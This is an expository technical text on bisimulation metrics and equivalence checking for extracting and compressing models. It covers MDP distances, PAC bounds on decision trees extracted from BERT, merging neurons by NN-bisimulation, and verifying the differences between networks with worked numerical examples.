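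The distance between u and v is also given by d, so the definition refers to itself, as the definition of a bisimulation does. We can find d by setting every distance to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round gives the differences in immediate reward, and each later round accounts for one more step. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that each round shrinks the disagreement between any two candidate distances to at most γ times its previous size. Exactly one distance therefore satisfies the formula, and it is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

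Suppose a network simulates a pump. A working pump earns 1 per hour, and a broken one earns nothing and stays broken. The probability that a working pump breaks in any given hour is 0.1 in the network but 0.2 in the two-state model extracted from it. There is only one action, and γ is 0.9.

- **Both broken.** The rewards are equal now and forever, so the distance is 0.
- **Working in the network, broken in the model.** The rewards differ by 1, and with probability 0.9 the pump is still working an hour later. So d = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × d, which gives 5.26.
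- **Both working.** The immediate rewards are equal. The cheapest plan matches 0.8 of the probability between the two working states and 0.1 between the two broken ones. The remaining 0.1 has to go from working to broken, at a cost of 5.26 per unit. So d = 0.9 × (0.8d + 0.1 × 5.26), which gives 1.69.

Tao and colleagues prove that the best total discounted rewards achievable from two states differ by at most the distance between them. In this example, the best total from a working pump is 5.26 in the network and 3.57 in the model. The difference of 1.69 equals the distance between the two states, so the bound is exact.

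Raising the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the distance between the working states of the same two systems from 0.15 to 4.37. The distance also takes longer to compute with a higher γ. According to Tao and colleagues, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward. For the pump, reaching an error below 0.01 takes at most 66 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 917 with γ = 0.99.

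Discounting can also hide late differences. Suppose an extracted model matches the original for 100 steps and then earns 1 less reward at every step. With γ = 0.9 the distance is about 0.0003, although an approximate bisimulation with rewards as its observations would need a tolerance of 1. The metric is useful when discounted reward is what matters, but it is a poor test for behaviour that appears only late in a run.

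Two papers can report different distances for the same pair of systems because they use different scales. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) multiplies the reward difference by 1 − γ, as Ferns and colleagues also suggest. With this scaling, rewards between 0 and 1 give distances between 0 and 1, and the pump's distance of 1.69 becomes 0.17.

Computing the metric requires a full list of states. The running time of Ferns and colleagues' method grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, so twice as many states take about 16 times as long. For continuous states, *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) calls direct computation infeasible and points to sampling and other approximations. Tao and colleagues give a bound that takes less computation for two processes with the same states, based only on the largest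 one-step differences. For the pump, this bound is 9 and the largest possible distance is 10, so it gives almost no information.

In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to predict what an agent would observe next, then learned simpler states from those networks. Ideally, two histories share a state exactly when they lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. They showed that these ideal states are the classes of the coarsest bisimulation of the environment. The learned states only approximate the ideal ones, and any errors in the network's predictions would carry over into the learned states. The bound on value also doesn't guarantee the same choices, because two systems can offer nearly the same best total reward but require different actions to achieve it.

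### Fewer inputs and an allowed chance of failure

Narrowing the input domain is often the simplest way to make a claim easier to check. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues studied four BERT-type language models, which learn by filling in missing words. They left the pronoun out of sentences such as "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" and recorded whether each model preferred "she" or "he". Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 sentences. A tree extracted from these answers describes the models only on sentences that fit this template.

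A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee also allows the claim of equivalence to fail occasionally. For an extracted tree, it means that the tree disagrees with the predictor on at most a share q of inputs, and that the chance of an unlucky sample making this false is at most p. Both q and p are defined over the same probability distribution of inputs.

The usual argument is short. A tree that disagrees with the predictor on more than a share q of inputs matches m random ones with probability at most (1 − q)^m, which is below e^(−qm). If there are N possible trees, the chance that any bad one matches the whole sample is at most N·e^(−qm). Keeping this below p requires

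m ≥ ln(N/p)/q

Ozaki and colleagues set q to 20% and p to 10%. They also derived sizes for trees that get up to k of the sampled sentences wrong.

| Tests in the tree | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 187 | 235 | 282 |
| 6 | 209 | 263 | 311 | 358 |
| 10 | 265 | 319 | 367 | 414 |
| 18 | 329 | 384 | 432 | 479 |

In the experiments, the trees disagreed with each of the four models on less than 20% of the training sentences, and trees with 18 tests matched all four. The most common rule was that a nurse is "she".

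The guarantee is weak for this purpose. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences (12.5%), so if all sentences are equally likely, a tree could be wrong on every sentence about a nurse and still meet the 20% limit. Several of the sample sizes are also larger than the whole input domain, so running the model on all 360 sentences would take fewer queries and leave no uncertainty.

The columns for k above 0 also rest on a proof that leaves out the number of ways to choose which sampled sentences the tree gets wrong. With that factor restored and the paper's own count of trees, the bound on the chance of failure for 18 tests and k = 15 is above 1, so it provides no guarantee. The k = 0 column does not have this problem.

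All the sample sizes assume that some tree of the permitted size matches the predictor perfectly. Without this assumption, a standard formula gives about 1,360 sentences for three tests instead of 132. It guarantees only that the tree is nearly as good as the best tree of that size, which may itself match the predictor poorly.

Testing a finished tree on fresh inputs avoids the assumption and requires far fewer inputs. Eleven random inputs without a disagreement are enough for the same 20% and 10%, because only one tree is being tested. Showing with 95% confidence that disagreement is below 1% requires 299 such inputs. For a system that runs over time, each input can be a whole run, so one-step errors don't have to be scaled up to the length of the run. But a PAC guarantee always allows the models to differ by any amount on some inputs, whereas an approximate bisimulation limits the difference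 on every input.

### Shorter runs and weaker observers

Limiting the length of a run, or *horizon*, can make a match possible where none exists for unlimited time. For the rounded copy with λ = 1.1, no tolerance holds forever, but a tolerance of 0.8 is enough for ten steps.

A short horizon also allows more merging. For example, a machine might count 1s modulo 1,000 and light a lamp at multiples of 1,000. No two of its states are bisimilar. But if an observer watches for only 100 steps, states 1 to 899 look the same, because the lamp stays off whatever the input. Merging them leaves 102 states. The smaller model correctly predicts the next 100 steps, but it cannot predict when the lamp will come on if the count is below 900.

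The observer may be limited in other ways. In *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026), the observer is an agent that has at most m internal states, acts for T steps and sees only part of its environment. The classical Myhill–Nerode theorem covers finite automata, where two beginnings of a sequence can share a state exactly when no continuation makes the automaton accept one and reject the other. Nixon merges two histories when no such agent can act in a way that makes the probabilities of later observations differ between them. For any fixed set of agents, this gives a unique smallest model that preserves everything those agents could observe.

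If histories merge when their distance is at most ε, and not only when it is zero, the value of any permitted agent's behaviour changes by at most

L·T·ε

L is the largest change in reward per unit of difference in the observations. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the total reward over ten steps changes by at most 0.1.

Nixon also gives a case where the bound is useless. In a standard test problem, an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The penalty is 100 for opening the wrong door and 1 for listening for the tiger first. The penalty for opening a door depends on where the tiger is, which the agent never directly observes, so L can be as high as 110. A model that preserves observations may then give a reader little information about what matters most.

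The result also depends on which agents the test allows. An agent with one internal state and a clock can listen at step one and open a door at step two. Without the clock, it has to follow the same rule at both steps. The main theorems in Nixon cover agents with clocks, while the larger experiments use agents without clocks, which can tell fewer histories apart. An extracted model that passes a test against weak agents may fail against agents that observe for longer, remember more or try different actions.

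### Detail against distortion

The tolerances so far are limits, and a model either stays within them or does not. Another approach puts a price on detail. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, borrows it from the theory of lossy compression, which covers things like smaller image files. The method looks for simplified states and actions that minimise

(information kept about states and actions) + β × (average distortion)

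Information is measured in bits. Distortion is how differently the original situation and its simplified version behave, which a bisimulation metric can measure. Raising β favours a closer match over a shorter description.

Suppose two equally common states are 0.1 apart. Keeping them separate takes one bit. Merging them saves the bit but creates an average distortion of 0.05, since one of the two stands in for both. If every state must belong to a single group, keeping these two separate is worthwhile only when β is above 20. Rosas's method also allows a state to belong partly to several groups, so detail can increase gradually. When each state belongs to only one group and distortion must be zero, the method reduces to exact bisimulation and its extension to actions.

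Rosas proves that the error in estimated value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ)

Rosas's agent starts with a coarse model and has two kinds of error. The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification itself. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, the agent adds detail to the model, because further practice on the coarse version would gain little. In small test problems, the agent got nearly optimal results with much less information about states and actions.

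The experiments tested agents learning tasks, so they do not show that people can read the resulting models. Bits are a rough measure of readability, and a state that belongs 30% to one group and 70% to another is hard to explain. The method also minimises average distortion, so a rare state can still have a large distortion.

### Choosing between simplicity and fidelity

Choosing a single weight, such as β or the α in the general formula for extraction, produces one model, and the user may never learn what model a slightly different weight would have produced. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead compute the whole set of *Pareto-optimal* models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is better on correctness or explainability without being worse on the other. Correctness is the share of sampled inputs on which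 a small decision diagram agrees with the predictor. Explainability is a score that is higher for diagrams with fewer nodes and with tests the user prefers.

In their main example, the predictor decides whether an aircraft on a runway can trust its camera. It happens to be a decision tree, although the other two predictors they tested are neural networks. They show three of the diagrams they found:

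| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day only | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Starting position and time | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Clouds, time and position | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The middle diagram can be stated in one sentence: trust the camera if the plane starts within 0.5 metres of the centre line, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. Moving from the first diagram to this one raises correctness by 29 points and lowers explainability by 6. Gaining another 4 points of correctness lowers explainability by 18 more. Adding the two scores with a weight on explainability would have selected the middle diagram for any weight between about 0.22 and 4.8, and the user would not have seen the alternatives. Some Pareto-optimal models are not selected for any weight.

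Torfah and colleagues search for the Pareto-optimal combinations of scores by writing the search as a logic problem, in which each satisfied condition earns points, and running a standard solver on it. Each model the solver finds rules out some combinations, and the search continues among the rest until none remain. The three predictors had between three and seven Pareto-optimal combinations each. The solver typically took less than 20 seconds per model, but one model took over 21 minutes.

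The correctness scores come from samples of 333 to 703 inputs, sizes that again assume some permitted diagram matches the predictor perfectly. The best of the three diagrams above scores 0.94, so the assumption is false if no permitted diagram does better. The formula that drops this assumption would require about 14,000 inputs instead of 333. A stronger statistical guarantee requires more inputs, which enlarge the solver's problem and slow the search. The explainability score depends on weights that the user sets, and a reader still needs to confirm that a high-scoring diagram is easy to follow.

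## How does bisimulation apply to the layers of a neural network?

Merging neurons can make a feedforward network smaller without changing its output. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If two neurons always have the same value, one neuron with adjusted outgoing weights can replace both. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) uses bisimulation to find such neurons from the network's weights, without running it on any data.

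### Equal sums of incoming weights

Prabhakar sorts the neurons of each layer into groups. The *pre-sum* of a neuron from a group in the layer below is the total weight on the connections from that group to the neuron. The grouping is an *NN-bisimulation* if any two neurons in the same group have

1. the same activation function,
2. the same bias, and
3. the same pre-sum from every group in the layer below.

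Prabhakar's condition requires only the totals to match, as Larsen and Skou's does for systems with random moves. Prabhakar adds up the weights arriving at a neuron, whereas Larsen and Skou add up the probabilities of the moves leaving a state. Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, point out that researchers who study random processes already knew Prabhakar's condition as exact lumpability.

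For example, take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Every bias is 0 and every hidden neuron uses ReLU. In the first hidden layer, A and B both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and C computes ReLU(x₂). The second hidden layer has these incoming weights:

| From | To D | To E | To F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 |

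The output is D + 2E − F.

A and B have identical weights, so they form a group. D receives 1 + 3 from this group and E receives 2 + 2, the same figures as in one of Prabhakar's examples. Both pre-sums are 4, and both neurons receive −1 from C, so D and E also form a group. F receives only 2 from A and B, so it stays on its own.

The merged network has one neuron per group, and the pre-sums become its weights. It has two neurons in each hidden layer and ten weights instead of eighteen. In the original network, if x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, then A and B are both 2 and C is 1. D and E are then both 7 and F is 5, so the output is 7 + 14 − 5 = 16. In the merged network, the neuron for D and E is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7, and the output is 3 × 7 − 5 = 16.

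The same reasoning works for any network. Suppose that on some input all the neurons in each group G of one layer share a value v_G. A neuron s in the next layer then receives

Σ PreSum(G, s)·v_G + bias of s, summing over all groups G

Two neurons in the same group have equal pre-sums and equal biases, so they receive the same total. They also have the same activation function, so they produce the same value. The proof goes layer by layer, starting at the inputs, each of which is its own group. It shows that every merged neuron has the same value as each neuron it replaces on every possible input, so the networks' outputs are also equal.

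### Finding the groups

Prabhakar finds the largest possible groups by partition refinement, the method of repeated splitting that also finds the quotient of a transition system:

1. Group the neurons in each layer that have the same activation function and bias.
2. Find a group whose members have different pre-sums from some group in the layer below, and split it by pre-sum.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group needs splitting.

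In the example, D, E and F each receive a total of 3 from the whole first hidden layer, so they stay together until C separates from A and B. F then splits off.

The result is the *coarsest* NN-bisimulation, meaning that every other NN-bisimulation of the network only divides its groups further. The running time is at most proportional to

n̂·(m + n log n)

for a network with n neurons and m connections that shrinks to n̂ neurons. Each round of splitting looks at every connection and sorts the neurons, and there can be at most about n̂ rounds. A network with 1,000 neurons and 250,000 connections would need a few hundred million basic steps even if nothing merged, which is easy for an ordinary computer. Ressi and colleagues note that connections only run upwards, so one pass from the first layer to the last is enough.

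The published algorithm starts with all the inputs in one group, which is safe only if they always have the same value. For instance, the neurons ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) both have a total incoming weight of 4, but with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 their values are 1 and 2. For the merged network to match the original on every input, the algorithm has to start with each input and each output in its own group.

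If the inputs are kept separate, two neurons in the first hidden layer can merge only if all their incoming weights are equal. Two neurons in the second layer can then merge only if they are exact duplicates once the first layer has been merged, and the same applies to each later layer. The method therefore removes duplicates one layer at a time. Weights with many decimal places are hardly ever equal, and Prabhakar acknowledges that in many networks few neurons would merge. Rounding the weights to a few allowed values makes duplicates more likely. If weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, a neuron with two inputs has nine possible sets of weights, so any ten such neurons with equal biases must include a duplicate. A neuron with ten inputs has 59,049 possible sets, so duplicates are guaranteed only in much larger groups of neurons.

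The same algorithm can test whether an extracted network matches the predictor it came from, provided both have the same number of layers. We treat the two as one network with shared inputs and no other connections between them, then use the algorithm to group their neurons. If each output is in the same group as its counterpart, the two networks compute the same function. A network always passes this test against its merged version. The test doesn't apply directly to a decision tree or a list of rules, because these have no layers of weights to compare.

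### Equal functions that the condition misses

Two networks can fail the test and still behave identically, because the pre-sum condition is sufficient for equal behaviour but not necessary. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(2x), and the output is their sum. ReLU(2x) is always twice ReLU(x), so a single ReLU(x) neuron with an outgoing weight of 3 would give the same output. But the two neurons cannot be merged under the pre-sum condition, because their pre-sums from x are 1 and 2.

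Ressi and colleagues extended the condition to cover such cases by letting neurons merge if their biases and pre-sums are equal after multiplying each neuron's values by its own positive scale factor. This works for ReLU, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, but not for S-shaped activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

The extended condition is correct for a single layer but needs a correction when neurons in the layer below have been merged in the same way. Let A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x). In the next layer, C has a weight of 1 from each of them, while D has a weight of 2 from A and 0 from B. The plain sums are both 2, so the published condition would merge C and D as equals. For x = 1, however, C is 3 and D is 2. Since B is always twice A, the weights from B must be doubled in the sums, which gives 3 for C and 2 for D.

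Other networks have redundancy only on the inputs that actually occur. If x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x − 1) is always zero and we can delete it. Serra, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, used an optimisation solver to prove which ReLU neurons are always off, or always on, over the whole of a stated input domain. A neuron that is always on computes a linear function, which makes it easier to merge with others. On networks that classify handwritten digits, their algorithm removed about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections without changing the output for any valid image. They had trained these networks with a penalty on large weights, which did not reduce accuracy at the level they used but is known to produce more neurons of this kind.

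For networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) gives an efficient algorithm that finds the smallest network with the same output on every input. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the algorithm can also merge two neurons whose incoming weights and biases are negatives of each other. But *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that minimising the number of neurons is NP-hard with just two hidden ReLU layers, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to be fast in every case. Prabhakar's algorithm is fast because it solves an easier problem. It finds the smallest network that merging under the pre-sum condition can produce, which may be much larger than the smallest network that computes the same function.

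### A tolerance on weights

To merge more neurons, Prabhakar also defines a version with a tolerance δ. A grouping is a *δ-NN-bisimulation* if neurons in the same group have the same activation function, biases that differ by at most δ, and pre-sums from each group in the previous layer that differ by at most δ. Setting δ to 0 gives the exact condition. The merged neuron takes its bias and incoming weights from members of its group, so the reduced network depends on which members are chosen.

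There may also be no single best grouping. Suppose three neurons each receive the same input x, with weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ is 0.2. The first two are close enough to merge, and so are the last two, but the first and third differ by 0.4. We can merge either pair, leaving two neurons, but we can't merge both pairs because that would put the first and third neurons in the same group. The exact condition avoids this problem because equality is transitive. If the first neuron equals the second and the second equals the third, all three can merge.

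The choice can matter a lot because the condition doesn't depend on a neuron's outgoing weights. Say the outgoing weights are 1, 1 and 10, and x is 1. The original output is 0.8 + 1.0 + 12 = 13.8. Merging the first two neurons with an incoming weight of 0.8 gives 1.6 + 12 = 13.6, an error of 0.2. Merging the last two with an incoming weight of 1.0 gives 0.8 + 11 = 11.8, an error of 2, although both groupings meet the same tolerance.

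Merging more neurons in one layer can also prevent merges in the next. Two neurons can merge if their pre-sums from each of two groups differ by δ in the same direction. If those two groups are combined, the difference becomes 2δ and the neurons can no longer merge. Checking a proposed grouping takes only one pass over the connections, but Prabhakar leaves heuristics for finding a good grouping to future work.

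### How the error grows with depth

A small δ does not guarantee a small error in the output, because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. Let e_i be the largest difference, in layer i, between a neuron in the original network and the merged neuron that replaces it. We can bound e_i using these quantities:

- n, the number of neurons in a layer
- w, the largest weight, ignoring its sign
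- p, the number of groups in a layer
- M, a limit on the size of any neuron's value in the original network
- L, the activation function's Lipschitz constant, which is the most it can multiply a difference between two inputs (1 for ReLU)

Before the activation function, the totals that the two neurons receive can differ for three reasons. The values from the layer below may be wrong. There are at most n of them, each off by at most e_(i−1) and multiplied by a weight of at most w, so they contribute at most nw·e_(i−1). The merged weights may also be wrong. There are at most p of them, each off by at most δ, and they multiply values that can be as large as M + e_(i−1) in the reduced network, so they contribute at most pδ(M + e_(i−1)). Finally, the bias can be off by δ. Adding these up and multiplying by L gives

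e_i ≤ c·e_(i−1) + d, where c = L(nw + pδ) and d = L(pM + 1)δ

The inputs are identical, so e₀ = 0. The inequality is like the one for the rounded copy of a dynamical system, with layers in place of time steps and c in place of λ, so the bound again levels off if c is below 1 and grows exponentially if c is above 1.

If n = 50, w = 0.1, p = 10, δ = 0.001, M = 1 and L = 1, then c = 5.01 and d = 0.011.

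| Layers | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 43 |

The guarantee is still useful after two layers but worthless after six, because the original values never exceed 1. Lowering the six-layer bound to 0.066 would require a δ of about 0.0000015, and few neurons are likely to match that closely.

The true error may be far smaller, because the bound assumes that every weight has the maximum size and that all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated and equally likely to have either sign, 50 errors of size e multiplied by weights of 0.1 would typically add up to about 0.1 × √50 × e, or 0.71e. Errors would then shrink from layer to layer. This isn't guaranteed for every input, but someone who needs a guarantee can compute the largest output difference between the two networks directly.

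Prabhakar's bound has the same exponential form, but the theorem misprints (2a)^k as (2/a)^k, where a = Lnw and k is the number of layers. With a = 5, the printed version would make the error negative. The proof also bounds the neurons' values by a multiple of the largest input, which is wrong for networks with biases because a ReLU neuron with a bias of 1 has the value 1 even when every input is 0. Using M instead avoids this problem. Because the proof applies the same bound to the reduced network, it omits the pδ term in c. It also doubles the error at every layer, which the direct derivation shows is unnecessary. With the misprint corrected and M used for the neurons' values, the theorem's formula gives about 1,200 for the six-layer example.

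### Merging neurons in practice

Prabhakar reports no experiments, so evidence about how much merging is possible comes from related methods.

Ressi and colleagues tested their method on layers they had deliberately made redundant. In one network, they kept 32 of the 128 neurons in a layer, overwrote the incoming weights of the other 96 with combinations of those 32, and briefly retrained the other layers. When all the layer's weights were positive, they could remove the 96 extra neurons with no loss. When the weights had mixed signs, accuracy fell quickly, because ReLU(a + b) equals ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) only if a and b do not have opposite signs. These tests show how merging affects a known kind of redundancy, but they do not measure how much redundancy ordinary training produces.

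In *Neural Network Compression by Approximate Differential Equivalence*, Dhiman, Passarella and colleagues (2026) rewrote each trained network as a system of differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time, and merged neurons whose equations matched within a single tolerance. On artificial data and public benchmarks for predicting numbers, this removed a substantial share of the weights while preserving accuracy. At similar sizes, the merged networks compared favourably with those from two pruning methods, one of which deletes the smallest weights. This may be because merging passes on a neuron's contribution, whereas deleting the neuron discards any information it still carried, a drawback of pruning that *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes. But preserving accuracy does not guarantee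 that the compressed network behaves like the original.

One can compare neurons by the values they take instead of by their weights. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) groups neurons whose values all stay close to some number y on a given set of inputs and replaces them with the constant y. It then adds an error allowance to the next layer, so the reduced network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original's output. Any safety property that holds for the whole range therefore also holds for the original network on those inputs. The method can merge neurons with completely different weights, but a neuron that is nearly constant on one set of inputs may vary widely on another, so the reduced network explains the original only on the set it was built for.

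*Bisimulation-based reduction of neural network controllers* (Gupta and Prabhakar, 2025) applies bisimulation to networks that control a physical system. Two controllers whose outputs differ by at most ε on the same input soon receive different inputs, because their actions lead to different states. An earlier paper, *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024), therefore requires the outputs to differ by at most K times the difference between the inputs, plus ε. A merged network and the original meet this requirement if their outputs are within ε of each other on every input and the original multiplies differences between its inputs by at most K.

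For a system whose state is a single number x and which changes with each action u according to x′ = Ax + Bu, with A and B positive, their bound on the gap between the two states after k steps is

Bε·(r^k − 1)/(r − 1), where r = A + BK

With A = 0.9, B = 0.1, K = 2 and ε = 0.01, r is 1.1, and the bound grows from 0.016 after 10 steps to about 138 after 100. A deep network in a control loop can therefore amplify errors twice, first from layer to layer and then from step to step. In a rocket-landing case study, Habeeb and colleagues found that systems with different controllers stayed close in practice.

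### Is a smaller network easier to read?

Prabhakar mentions explainability only as a possible benefit, since people might find a smaller network easier to understand and would know how far it can differ from the original. Neither the definition nor the algorithm measures readability, and provably exact reductions can still leave very large networks. For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs has 89,400 connections. Removing 40% of them, as Serra and colleagues did with similar networks, would leave about 54,000.

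Exact merging does help with interpreting individual neurons. A merged neuron always has the same value as the neurons it replaces, so anyone who works out what it responds to has also worked out what each of them responds to. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs doesn't show what individual neurons respond to. But if a neuron responds to a confusing mixture of features, so does the merged neuron that replaces it.

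How a network is organised may matter more than how many neurons it has. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) measured how well networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons divide into clusters with strong internal connections and weak connections between them. Gradually removing 90% of the weights during further training made the networks easier to divide. A reader could then study one cluster at a time, although this pruning does not preserve the network's original function.

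Merging can also make a network harder to divide into parts that a reader can study separately. Suppose two identical neurons each feed a different cluster. The merged neuron feeds both clusters, so they now share a component, even though the network computes exactly the same function with one neuron fewer.

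## How is the largest difference between two networks computed?

The error bound for merged neurons uses only the weights, often overestimates the true error, and applies only to networks made by merging. A more direct approach, which works for any two networks with the same inputs and outputs, is to look for the largest difference between them. A guarantee requires an upper bound on this difference over the whole input domain, and random tests can give only a lower bound.

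### One network that outputs the difference

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, join the two networks into one:

1. Give both networks the same input, and place their first layers side by side.
2. Do the same with the later layers, with zero weights between the two networks so that neither affects the other.
3. If one network has fewer layers, copy its last hidden values upwards unchanged until the deeper network catches up.
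4. Add a final layer that subtracts one output from the other.

With f for the original network and g for the smaller one, the merged network outputs f(x) − g(x) for any input x. Existing verification tools can then bound the set of values it outputs over the whole input domain X. The *approximate bisimulation error* is the size of the largest value in that set:

ε = max ‖f(x) − g(x)‖, over all x in X

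The printed definition takes the largest ε for which the two networks are approximately bisimilar. That would be infinite, because networks that are approximately bisimilar for one ε are also approximately bisimilar for every larger ε. The intended value is evidently the smallest such ε. The definition treats each network as a single step, so ε measures only differences between their outputs, not between their hidden layers.

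How good the bound is depends on how the tool handles the set of values. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x), g(x) = ReLU(0.9x), and x lies between −1 and 1. An exact method splits the domain at zero, where both neurons switch on. Below zero both outputs are 0, and above zero they differ by 0.1x, so the largest difference, ε, is 0.1. A cruder method bounds each output separately, with f between 0 and 1 and g between 0 and 0.9, and so can only bound the difference by 1. That bound combines f's highest value with g's lowest, although no input produces both. Many tools overestimate the difference in this way because an exact method may have to split the domain again at every neuron.

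### Small stand-ins for collision-avoidance networks

In their first experiment, Xiang and Shao generated a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons on its outputs. They obtained ε = 26.12, so the large network's output always lies within 26.12 of the small one's. That would be an error of about 0.3% if the outputs ranged over 10,000, but if they ranged over 50, we could learn almost nothing about the large network's output from the small one's.

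The second experiment used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Xiang and Shao replaced 27 of them with networks that had two hidden layers of 10 neurons, which cut the weights in each from about 13,000 to 200. They then checked one safety property, roughly that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

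To carry a proof from the small network to the original, they enlarged the set of forbidden outputs by a safety margin of ε on every side.

| Result from the small network | Original network | Number | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 18 | 0.0013–0.0254 |
| Undecided | Safe | 6 | 0.0369–0.1838 |
| Undecided | Unsafe | 3 | 0.0018–0.0067 |

Among the safe original networks, the safety proof carried over in every case where ε was at most 0.0254 and in none where it was 0.0369 or more. The three unsafe originals could not be proved safe, however small ε was. Running the original on an input where the small network fails might settle such cases quickly.

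Xiang and Shao report a significant saving in time, with checks taking 2,238 seconds for the 27 original networks and 13 seconds for the small ones. But the nine undecided cases still need a check of the original, and those nine checks took 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds. The saving is therefore about 433 seconds, or 19%, before adding the time to compute ε, which they don't report. Because the merged network contains the whole original, bounding its output could take as long as checking the original directly. If computing ε took just over 16 seconds per network on average, it would cancel the saving. The method is more useful if one value of ε can be used to check many properties.

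Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues had already argued in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that combining two networks into a single network would cancel the gains from making one of them smaller. Their method passes a set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set whenever a ReLU neuron could be either on or off, and then passes each piece through the second network. On a piece where no neuron can switch, both outputs are linear, so the largest difference is easy to find. On limited input regions, the method proved that two ACAS Xu networks stayed within 0.05 of smaller networks trained to imitate them, in 85 and 109 seconds. A competing method took 320 seconds on one pair and ran out of time after three hours on the other.

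These small networks resemble extracted models in that they learned from a larger network's outputs, but neither team tested whether people could understand them.

### Close scores and equal decisions

Two networks are *ε-equivalent* if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. Classifiers can instead be tested for *top-1 equivalence*, which requires both networks to give the same label the highest score on every input.

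Top-1 equivalence and equivalence within ε do not imply each other. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by 0.02 in each score but lead to different decisions, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) differ by 0.3 and lead to the same decision. An extracted model used to explain loan decisions therefore needs top-1 equivalence, while one used to predict a steering angle needs a small ε.

ε-equivalence guarantees that two networks make the same decision wherever one label leads by more than 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies this rule to pruned networks and also covers the opposite case. If the expected label trails by at least 2ε on some input to the pruned network, the original's decision changes there too, so a pruned network can sometimes be used to prove that the original is unsafe.

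A failed check produces a specific input on which the two models disagree, and that input can help build a better model. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, used such inputs to decide how coarsely they could round a network's weights. Their program proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier searches for an input whose label changes. If it finds one, the program's next proposal must preserve that input's original label. They tested the loop on networks with at most 300 ReLU neurons. The same loop could improve an extracted tree by adding each input on which the models disagree to the tree's training data.

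### Why no method is fast on every pair

For ReLU networks, proving ε-equivalence and proving top-1 equivalence are both *coNP-complete*. Finding an input on which two networks disagree is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one is slow. Here, the proposed solution can be a pattern of which neurons are on and which are off. Given that pattern, both networks become linear formulas, and a standard algorithm can quickly find a disagreement that fits the pattern or show that none exists. But n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns. Proving that no pattern contains a disagreement is the complement of this problem, so it belongs to the class coNP. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class.

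The proof of hardness rests on the fact that ReLU neurons can do logic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not q" is 1 − q, and "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" is

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 0 when all three are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. A network can compute n such clauses and add the results, and the total is n exactly when every clause is true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true is 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem.

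An input between 0 and 1 could make two contradictory statements both evaluate to 1. For example, x = 0.5 does this for "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x". The proof therefore adds neurons that show whether each input is close to 0 or 1, and requires every input to be close to one of them.

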